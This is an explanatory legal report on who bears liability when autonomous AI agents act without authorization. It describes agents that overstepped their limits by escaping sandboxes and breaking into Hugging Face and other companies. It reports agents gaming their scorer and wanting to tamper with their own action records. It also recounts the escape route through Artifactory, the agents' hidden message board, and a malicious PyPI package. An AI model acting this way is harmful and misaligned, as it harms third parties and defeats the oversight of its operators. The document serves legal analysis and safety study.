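# Who answers for an autonomous AI agent's unauthorized actions: the operator's responsibility and how blame is divided

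## The parties, the rules of liability and what a presumption would change

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running code or using accounts, to reach a goal someone has set. That person does not dictate each step, so an agent can pursue a legitimate goal by means that nobody approved, and it can harm people who have never dealt with the company running it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, traces the legal difficulty to this loosened link between what people intend and what the system does. The difficulty had become a practical one by the summer of 2026, when models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic broke containment and hacked other companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*. Most of the rules that courts would apply are much older than AI. They come largely from tort law, which lets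 an injured person claim compensation from a wrongdoer without having a contract with them.

In an invented case, a furniture retailer tells its agent to finish a report on delivery prices by Monday, using the company's own files. Some of the prices are missing. An engineer at the retailer forgot to close the agent's internet connection, and the agent finds a server belonging to a small haulage firm that has never done business with the retailer. A member of the haulier's staff left its administrator password in a public code repository. The agent logs in, copies the price lists and overwrites the booking database along the way. The report arrives on time, but the haulier can't take bookings for two days and pays a specialist to restore its data.

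### The parties

The haulier is the injured party. The retailer is the operator, the organization that runs the agent, sets its goal and grants its access (European Union law calls this the "deployer"). The employee who typed the request is the user. A developer trained the model inside the agent, a software supplier may have built the program that connects the model to files and websites, and a cloud host may rent out the computers that run it all. If the retailer had hired a contractor to set up the agent, the open connection might be the contractor's mistake. If the task had been a test of the model, an evaluator (an outside organization that builds or runs such tests) might have written the task or configured the machines.

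One company may fill several of these roles. A developer that runs its own model in its own laboratory is also the operator. Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly, 2025) defines the roles by what each party does. A developer designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a system and has direct control over its technical methods, training data or parameters. Under that definition, a retailer that trained its model further on its own sales records could also count as a developer, while an evaluator that tested a model without any such control would not. The supply chain can also have gaps. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, points to the business that builds an agent on an open model, which anybody may download, and runs it on a rented cloud. The model's developer may not know the business exists.

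### Two senses of "unauthorized"

The agent's login was unauthorized in two ways. It went against the instructions of its operator, the retailer, which had told it to use the company's own files. The haulier, which owns the server, had not permitted it either. Either can happen alone. An agent that deletes its operator's archive against orders affects nobody else's property. An agent that logs into a shopping site at its operator's request, when the site's owner has forbidden such agents, lacks only the owner's permission. A US federal court distinguished between the two kinds of permission in March 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

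The owner's permission mostly decides whether anyone has wronged the haulier, while the operator's instructions help decide whether the operator is responsible for that wrong. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts applying US agency law, the rules on people who act for others, to consider settings and permission toggles as well as typed instructions. It also expects them to find implied authority where a user has repeatedly let an agent perform a kind of task without stepping in. If the retailer had watched its agent collect data from strangers' servers for months without objecting, it would struggle to argue that this login was unauthorized.

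### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that it often settles who bears a loss where no contract does, which is the haulier's position. The haulier would have to prove four things:

- Duty: the retailer owed some care to strangers whose systems its agent could reach.
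- Breach: a reasonably careful company would have closed the connection, limited the agent to named sites or had someone watch it.
- Causation: with the connection closed, the agent would not have got in.
- Damage: the haulier lost bookings and paid for repairs. Courts in England and the United States are often reluctant to award purely financial losses in negligence, so the retailer may contest this part as well.

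Breach will probably be the hardest of the four to prove, because few settled standards exist for running an agent. Frankfurt Kurnit expect courts to examine how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored it and responded to trouble, and warn that conduct which looks reasonable today may look negligent once practice matures. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light and nobody needs its internal data. The haulier could try the same argument, since a properly controlled agent does not log in with a stranger's password. But the red-light example involves only one vehicle, whereas the login could reflect a lapse by the retailer, its contractor, the software supplier or the developer, and the haulier would still have to say which.

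Causation raises a similar problem when several lapses combine. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement in July 2026 on how English law treats harm from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes an addition to the statement that covers cases where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A claimant may then need to prove only that a party "materially contributed to the damage". The UKJT saw no reason in principle not to apply that rule to AI cases. A defendant may point to a superseding cause, a later event so independent that it ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability. The retailer might say that the agent's improvised login was such an event. The haulier would reply that agents are meant to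 improvise and that the retailer should have foreseen it.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however much care the defendant took. The haulier would have to prove that the agent did the damage, and the retailer's precautions would be no defence. If the retailer had closed the connection, restricted the agent and tested it, but the agent got out through a flaw nobody knew about, the haulier would probably lose in negligence but would win under strict liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. A small incident described in Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) suggests that the worry is real. OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without authorization, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against that kind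 of irreversible step. Even so, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, US judges who see AI as socially useful will probably not hold its makers strictly liable.

Vicarious liability is the liability of one party, typically an employer, for a wrong committed by another. If a human clerk at the retailer had broken into the server to finish the report, the haulier could have sued the retailer, provided that the wrong was closely enough connected with the clerk's job. Under English law the retailer would not be vicariously liable for an AI agent that did the same. Mishcon de Reya report the UKJT's reasoning that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. The engineer who left the connection open is a legal person, so the retailer could be vicariously liable for that mistake. The UKJT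 also discusses non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, which a party cannot discharge by handing the work to someone or something else. A party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm caused by an AI, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. This would rarely help a haulier with no prior relationship to the retailer.

### Dividing the loss

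The retailer left a connection open, and the haulier left a password publicly accessible. Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss by percentage among everyone at fault, often including the injured party. English lawyers call the injured party's fault contributory negligence, and the UKJT confirms that it can reduce an award for AI harm as it can any other award.

If the retailer and its contractor are both liable, how much the haulier can collect from each depends on the liability rule. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the whole award from either one, and whoever pays must then recover the other's share. Under several liability, it can collect only each defendant's own percentage. The choice of rule matters most when one defendant is bankrupt, because the solvent defendant absorbs the missing share under joint and several liability, while the haulier absorbs it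 under several liability.

A party that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others at fault. Indemnity is a duty, usually set by contract, to cover another party's liability. The retailer's contract with its software supplier might require the supplier to pay for the agent's unauthorized actions, or it might require the retailer to pay. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks that many of the first significant disputes may be between businesses and their vendors over such terms. The haulier signed no such contract, so these terms do not limit its claim.

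### Four rules that people call a presumption

Proposals to "presume" the operator responsible can mean quite different things in court. Four rules often go by the name.

| Rule | What the injured party must prove | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the burden of proof | The damage, and whatever else the rule does not presume | Prove that it took care, or that its lapse did not cause the damage |
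| Attributing the agent's act to the operator | That the agent did the act, that the act would be a wrong if the operator had done it, and the damage | Dispute any of these, but not whose act it was |
| Liability without fault | That the agent caused the damage | Prove one of the exceptions that the law allows |
| Removing one defense | Everything it would otherwise have to prove | Use any other defense |

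Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026, whose new liability rules apply from September 30, 2026, presumes that a violation caused the damage, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). At the drafting stage, the legal guide Legal 500 described the presumption as tied to breach of a duty under the EU's AI Act, and the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that it would lighten the burden of proof without eliminating it. An Italian haulier would still have to show that the retailer broke a rule before the retailer had to show that the breach did not cause the damage. A presumption that the retailer had failed to take care would help the haulier more, since the retailer would have to produce its test records and logs and persuade the court that they were good enough.

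Attribution deals with a different obstacle, the defence that the software, not the company, did it. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court as calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google had chosen to publish those summaries on its own pages. A break-in that the operator's instructions ruled out is harder to attribute to the operator, though its later conduct can make this easier. Frankfurt Kurnit explain that under the US doctrine of ratification, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act may count as having authorized it. If the retailer's managers learn where the prices came from and use the report anyway, the retailer risks being treated as having authorized the login. Attribution does not by itself make the act wrongful, and where a wrong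 requires intent, the haulier must still prove it.

Liability without fault is strict liability. Calling it a presumption is misleading, because the operator cannot rebut it by proving that it took care. Removing a single defense is by far the weakest of the four. California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, does this by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Californian haulier would still have to prove its whole negligence case.

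Under a presumption of responsibility in the full sense, the operator answers for the agent unless the operator proves a stated excuse. How strict the rule is depends mostly on which excuses it allows. If proof of reasonable care is enough, the rule is negligence with the burden of proof reversed. If the only excuses are a natural disaster or the victim's own deliberate act, it is close to strict liability.

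### Whether any legal system has such a presumption

Vietnam, Italy, England and Wales, the United States and the European Union have no general presumption of this kind against operators of AI agents. Vietnam comes closest. Under Article 29 of its AI law, which took effect on March 1, 2026, the deployer must compensate the injured party when a high-risk system causes damage although everyone managed, operated and used it according to the regulations (*Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, translation published by Viet Nam News). The deployer is exempt only if the damage came entirely from the injured party's intentional fault, or in cases of force majeure (an extraordinary event outside anyone's control) or emergency. Leaving a password in public is careless rather than intentional, so it would not free the deployer under the intentional-fault exception.

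However, the rule covers high-risk systems, not agents as such. The government's list, issued under a decision of June 30, 2026, has 46 entries in transport, ethnicity and religion, education, healthcare, banking and judicial proceedings, according to China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*. Thuy Dung (2026), in *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, gives the example of a system that automatically tests and ranks learners. A retailer's reporting agent belongs to none of those sectors, so the haulier would most likely have to rely on ordinary civil law.

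The gap is wider elsewhere. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which contained rebuttable presumptions of causation, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). British regulators hold that an organization is equally responsible for complying with the law however autonomous its agents are, according to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. But that position concerns duties owed to regulators and gives the haulier no presumption in a claim for damages. In the United States, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents and Congress is drafting bills.

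It is less certain whether any other country has such a rule. In January 2026 the UKJT referred to the lack of any AI-specific liability regime in England and Wales "(and elsewhere)", according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). Vietnam's legislature had passed Article 29 the month before, so the remark is weak evidence that no other country has one.

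### Who pays first, and who bears the loss

Article 29 also leaves open who finally bears the loss after the operator pays. The deployer may ask the provider, the developer or others to reimburse it "if there is an agreement between the parties". According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the party closest to the harm pays first, and developers are not automatically liable unless there is fault, a contract term or some other legal basis. An operator whose supplier refused to agree to reimbursement may bear the whole loss, even if the flaw was in the model.

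Others would place more of the loss on developers. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the UKJT's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers taking a share when their choices contributed. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers.

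A court or legislature can accept all of that and still make the retailer pay the haulier first. The haulier knows whose agent entered its server but may be unable to find out whether a setting, a program or a model caused the entry. The retailer has the logs and the contracts, and can pursue the other parties. Each incident, statute and proposal therefore raises the questions of who must pay the injured party first and who bears the loss in the end, and the answers can differ.

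## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not authorized the agents to use the internet, and Hugging Face had not authorized them to enter its servers. OpenAI had trained the models and was running them, so it was both developer and operator. A court would not have to divide the blame between those two roles, and could look at what one company knew and when.

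The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that keep its public products from doing dangerous hacking work. It relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The agents could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Artifactory could reach the internet, and the agents escaped through it.

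### What OpenAI knew and decided

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On May 8 an agent that could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that should have worked alone now had an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but OpenAI reconstructed much of this sequence afterwards.

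On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued, generating so much activity that Artifactory went down late on July 4.

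OpenAI did not intervene until July 5, when its investigators found that Artifactory was compromised at administrator level. They took it offline that day, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not understand what it meant, although the June 27 responders had already identified it.

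A day after the restart, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw and rebuilt the message board. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Between July 11 and 13, agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on July 19, connected this to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

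### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, according to their recorded reasoning, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers.

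Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had written in its first disclosure that the models broke in to get test solutions. The agents wanted this information because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and hoped to trick the scorer into giving a pass. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions.

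A claimant could use as evidence that OpenAI had a running commentary in which its agents described what they were doing and why they shouldn't, and that nobody was reading it. The investigators provide little evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, though. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they spent six days on the premises and concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine. The May training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the three investigators state that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. The evidence about the decisions of June 27 and July 7 therefore comes from OpenAI's own account. A court could order the company to produce the underlying messages and logs.

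### The four elements of negligence

No court has applied negligence law to these facts, but OpenAI has published enough to show roughly how a negligence claim by Hugging Face would work in California, where OpenAI is based.

**Duty.** California law generally requires people to take ordinary care not to injure others. A company that runs hacking tests with its usual filters off would struggle to argue that it owed no duty of care to the owners of systems its agents might reach. OpenAI was also a customer of Hugging Face, so the two had a closer relationship than the retailer and the haulier. The terms of that relationship might also support a contract claim, or might limit what Hugging Face could recover.

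**Breach.** American judges sometimes describe carelessness with Judge Learned Hand's formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L (B < P × L). Nobody can put real numbers into this for Hugging Face, but the formula shows why the date matters. In early May, OpenAI had some reason to think P was low. By July 7, it knew that agents in this very evaluation had taken over the service that stood between them and the internet. A longer pause would have delayed research, but P was now much higher.

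Monitoring would have been a smaller step than a pause. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and ran it on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has improved those monitors since the incident, and with the incident in mind, so the July version might have done worse.

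OpenAI could also have checked the tasks more carefully. ExploitGym's creators say that some may be impossible, and 198 of the 898 were tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping them, or giving agents a way to report a broken task, would have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

OpenAI has a serious answer to this. It had tested its sandbox and cut off direct internet access, and the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. After July 5 it removed the shared password from new runs, blocked the flaw it had found and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. It left the filters off because a test of maximum hacking ability with them on would partly measure the filters. Such tests are themselves a form of care, since companies run them to find out how dangerous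 a model is before releasing it. The agents' actions were also unintended, and the title of Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) stresses this with the words "Harm Without Malicious Intent". That helps OpenAI less, because negligence doesn't require intent.

A jury could accept all of this for the original design of the sandbox. The restart is much harder to defend, and OpenAI has partly conceded the point. In a technical report published on August 26, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post that day it changed "could have" to "should have". American courts generally let a claimant use a defendant's own statements against it, and Hugging Face's lawyers would quote the post.

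**Causation.** If OpenAI had kept the evaluations off after July 5, these agents would not have been running on July 11. The argument about monitoring is weaker, because alerts help only if someone acts on them, and on June 27 staff looked at one and let the run continue. The model behind most of the attack was in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the model's probing of off-limits systems, and thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July. If so, a response in late May might have produced a less dangerous model.

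**Damage.** Hugging Face had to investigate, replace stolen credentials and secure its servers. Much of that cost is financial, which makes it harder to recover in negligence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak recover lost income, because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage. Hugging Face could reply that the agents ran their own code on its machines and changed things there, which is closer to property damage than a drop in local trade is. It would probably win that argument.

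### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI's best defense is that nobody could have expected the attack. The company describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Even one of the outside investigators was surprised, judging by the title of her Planned Obsolescence essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

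But in negligence law, it is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact sequence of events was not, so much depends on how a court describes the harm. Few people in June would have predicted that 700 agents would organize themselves on a message board and attack one company for three days. It was much easier to predict that an agent in a hacking test would escape its sandbox and use somebody else's password.

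OpenAI's records contain examples of that. On May 13 an agent in training used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a file. On May 26 agents found six more such tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July intrusion. The activity could still count as a warning if someone at OpenAI knew of it at the time or should have known.

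The same condition applies to an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Its maintainers suspended new registrations in May because of apparently malicious activity, which researchers have since attributed to OpenAI's agents, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). But a negligence claim doesn't require a harmful task, because a harmless one can still lead to a foreseeable break-in.

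The researchers say that OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role. If that is right, Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to tell the maintainers. The second would be worse for OpenAI if it knew before July. But a company that can't tell from its records whether its agents have attacked someone is also monitoring them poorly, and a claimant could argue that this was careless.

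Other AI companies had seen similar behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, asserts that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this behavior. If so, the paper would be awkward for OpenAI at trial. OpenAI calls this sort of cheating a long-standing problem that it has studied for a decade.

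The warnings of June 27 and July 5 are stronger than any of these, because OpenAI's employees saw them as they happened and they concerned the same evaluation and the same service. It doesn't help OpenAI much that senior people hadn't heard about the message board, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. OpenAI may be able to argue with some force that the scale of the attack was unforeseeable, but the same argument about the escape looks weak.

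### How OpenAI described the failure

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued early on, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, that OpenAI had presented a failure of its own controls as proof of how capable its models were. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. In her view, OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment. She expects lawmakers who accept the more dramatic version to turn to kill switches when they need security standards, rules on liability to third parties and audits of testing practices.

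Klonick concluded on July 29, four weeks before the technical report, that "someone left the door open." The later evidence does not fully support this, because the agents got out through previously unknown flaws and some of what they did was new. But the report does support her view of the company's choices. People decided to let the June run continue and to restart in July, and they either decided to leave the monitors off these tests or never decided to turn them on.

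Her criticism also matters for liability, because calling a harm unprecedented makes it sound unforeseeable. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in "an unprecedented event" that deserved "an unprecedented response" when he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that the incident would cost OpenAI more if it were seen as a machine's escape, while an engineer's misconfiguration would call for an apology rather than a fund.

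That may be true of public pressure, but the opposite is true in negligence law. A claimant can prove a misconfiguration, and a jury can call it careless. If Delangue's version means an escape that no reasonable precaution would have stopped, OpenAI would owe as much in damages only under strict liability.

### Other people's weaknesses and superseding cause

OpenAI was not the only party whose security failed, so it could argue that somebody else's failure was a superseding cause, which would end its liability. Courts make this hard to prove, because an intervening act does not usually end liability if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

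The California Supreme Court applied the principle in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced each other to catch him, and one forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The station argued that the teenagers had caused the death. The court held the station liable because such a contest could be expected to lead to reckless driving.

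The agents' own decisions are the most obvious candidate for a superseding cause in OpenAI's case, but a weak one. An agent is not a legal person, so the blame can't pass to it, and even if a court treated it like one, a plaintiff could still cite *Weirum*. OpenAI set hard tasks, some of them apparently impossible, for models whose training had rewarded persistence and at times cheating, and then relied on a sandbox to contain the results.

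Artifactory, which JFrog supplied, had several serious flaws, and the agents might never have got out without them. But the flaws existed before OpenAI started the tests, so they look more like a second cause alongside OpenAI's conduct than a later event. By July 6, OpenAI also knew that its agents could find unreported flaws in Artifactory, so it was foreseeable that they would find another.

JFrog could still owe OpenAI a share if it had been careless, although a previously unknown flaw doesn't prove carelessness. Contracts may also block such a claim. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, expects the operator to be liable and warns that suing a vendor afterwards rarely works because the disclaimers tend to hold. He was talking about companies that use a vendor's AI model for security testing, but a contract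 for package software could contain a similar disclaimer.

Some Hugging Face users had carelessly left working credentials where anyone could find them. But agents had already used such credentials in May, and a hacking agent can be expected to look for exposed passwords. The credentials opened only the users' own accounts, and the agents had to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach the production servers. A court might assign these users a small share of the fault, but it would be unlikely to find that their carelessness relieved OpenAI of its own.

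Some of the people with poor security were also victims. Besides the Hugging Face accounts, the agents got into four accounts on four other services, using one as a staging post and another to store data. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. That customer could have a claim against OpenAI but could also face an argument that the missing login contributed to the harm at Hugging Face.

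OpenAI's most promising argument is that Hugging Face was partly at fault. Hugging Face's servers had at least two previously unknown flaws in the way they handled datasets. Once inside, the agents went from a single server process to administrator-level control of several clusters in less than 13 hours, which suggests that internal security was too weak. Under California's comparative fault rule, however, this argument could only reduce Hugging Face's award.

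OpenAI may have made even that reduction harder to win. In its technical report, it presents the incident as proof that agents can defeat "hardened production environments", so it would have trouble telling a jury later that the same environment was negligently weak. Hugging Face also caught and contained the attack before OpenAI noticed its own agents' part in it.

None of these failures seems enough to end OpenAI's responsibility, though Hugging Face's own weaknesses could reduce the damages it recovers. If Hugging Face sued and won, it could seek payment from OpenAI first, and OpenAI could then try to recover part of the money from JFrog or, in theory, from the careless users.

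### No claim from the victim, and one from a nonprofit

Hugging Face has shown little interest in suing OpenAI. The Next Web judged a lawsuit unlikely because the two companies had praised each other in the two weeks after the disclosure. OpenAI gave Hugging Face a place in its trusted-access program, which provides models for cyber defense, and Delangue called the attack "quite mind-blowing". Apart from the computing, he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others could study them. At that stage Hugging Face had apparently published much more about the hack than OpenAI had, judging by the headline of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

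In early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, including its use of other accounts and services, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter makes it risky for OpenAI to lose the messages in which staff discussed the June alert and the July restart, though it doesn't accuse the company of anything. Alabama's attorney general has gone further and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to headlines collected in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026).

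The first lawsuit came on September 29, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the agents had not attacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a similar allegation, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. The warnings of May and June would matter here too, but LASST has to use them to prove knowledge, which is harder than proving that OpenAI should have foreseen the harm.

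LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and relies on the state's computer crime statute, which raises questions of intent that a negligence claim would not. LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's argument that OpenAI is responsible because it "is both the developer and deployer of the AI". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

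LASST may have trouble reaching those questions. It has to show that it was itself harmed, and it argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Hugging Face would have had no difficulty showing harm, but it is not a party to the lawsuit. LASST is asking for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorization. It seeks no damages, so even if it wins, the court will not decide who should pay for Hugging Face's losses.

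## Tests run with outside evaluators: Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face break-in, but laboratories also hire outside companies to test their models, and governments run their own tests. In 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked people and companies unconnected to the testing. A victim can blame the laboratory that trained the model, the evaluator that built the test, or both, and the laboratory and the evaluator each have a reason to blame the other.

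### What Anthropic found

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. It had begun its review a week earlier, after OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it entered real systems. All six involved test environments from Irregular, a startup that evaluates models for several leading laboratories.

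Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look.

Four of the six runs hit the same company, whose web domain happened to match the name Irregular had chosen for a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online, extracted credentials, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In each of those runs, the model eventually recognized that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

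Setup instructions inside the simulation mentioned a package that did not exist, so Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude stole credentials from it and used them to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

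Anthropic has since found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that the models attacked real systems because they took them for part of the exercise. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

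This revision affects how blame is divided. If a false prompt and an open connection misled an otherwise careful model, most of the fault lies with whoever set up the test. If the model was inclined to be reckless, more of the fault lies with the developer, which trained the model and had already described milder forms of the same behavior in its published safety reports.

### What each side could have checked

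Irregular could have tested the internet connection from inside its environment before each evaluation. One attempt to load a public web page would probably have revealed the problem. It could also have checked again that its fictional company names did not belong to real companies. Anthropic, which wrote the prompt and had the transcripts, could have told Claude which systems were off limits, asked for proof that the environment was sealed, and read more of the transcripts. Anthropic accepts that both sides could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet and monitoring the logs live would have helped.

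The dates strengthen the case against both companies. Anthropic's staff found three incidents within a day of starting to look, the earliest from April. If either company had spotted the January break-in when it happened, they could have closed the connection before any of the others.

Searching such records is hard, however, because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious commands, and an alarm that responds to them will go off constantly. Even Anthropic's later scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. But in a test that is supposed to have no internet access, the evaluator can block every outside connection without judging whether it looks malicious.

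Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) goes further than the July post. In it, the company concedes that it had depended mostly on "a single layer of defense", namely a correctly configured test environment. Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It now asks outside evaluators that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to instruct the model ("You should not access the internet") instead of giving it a description that may be false.

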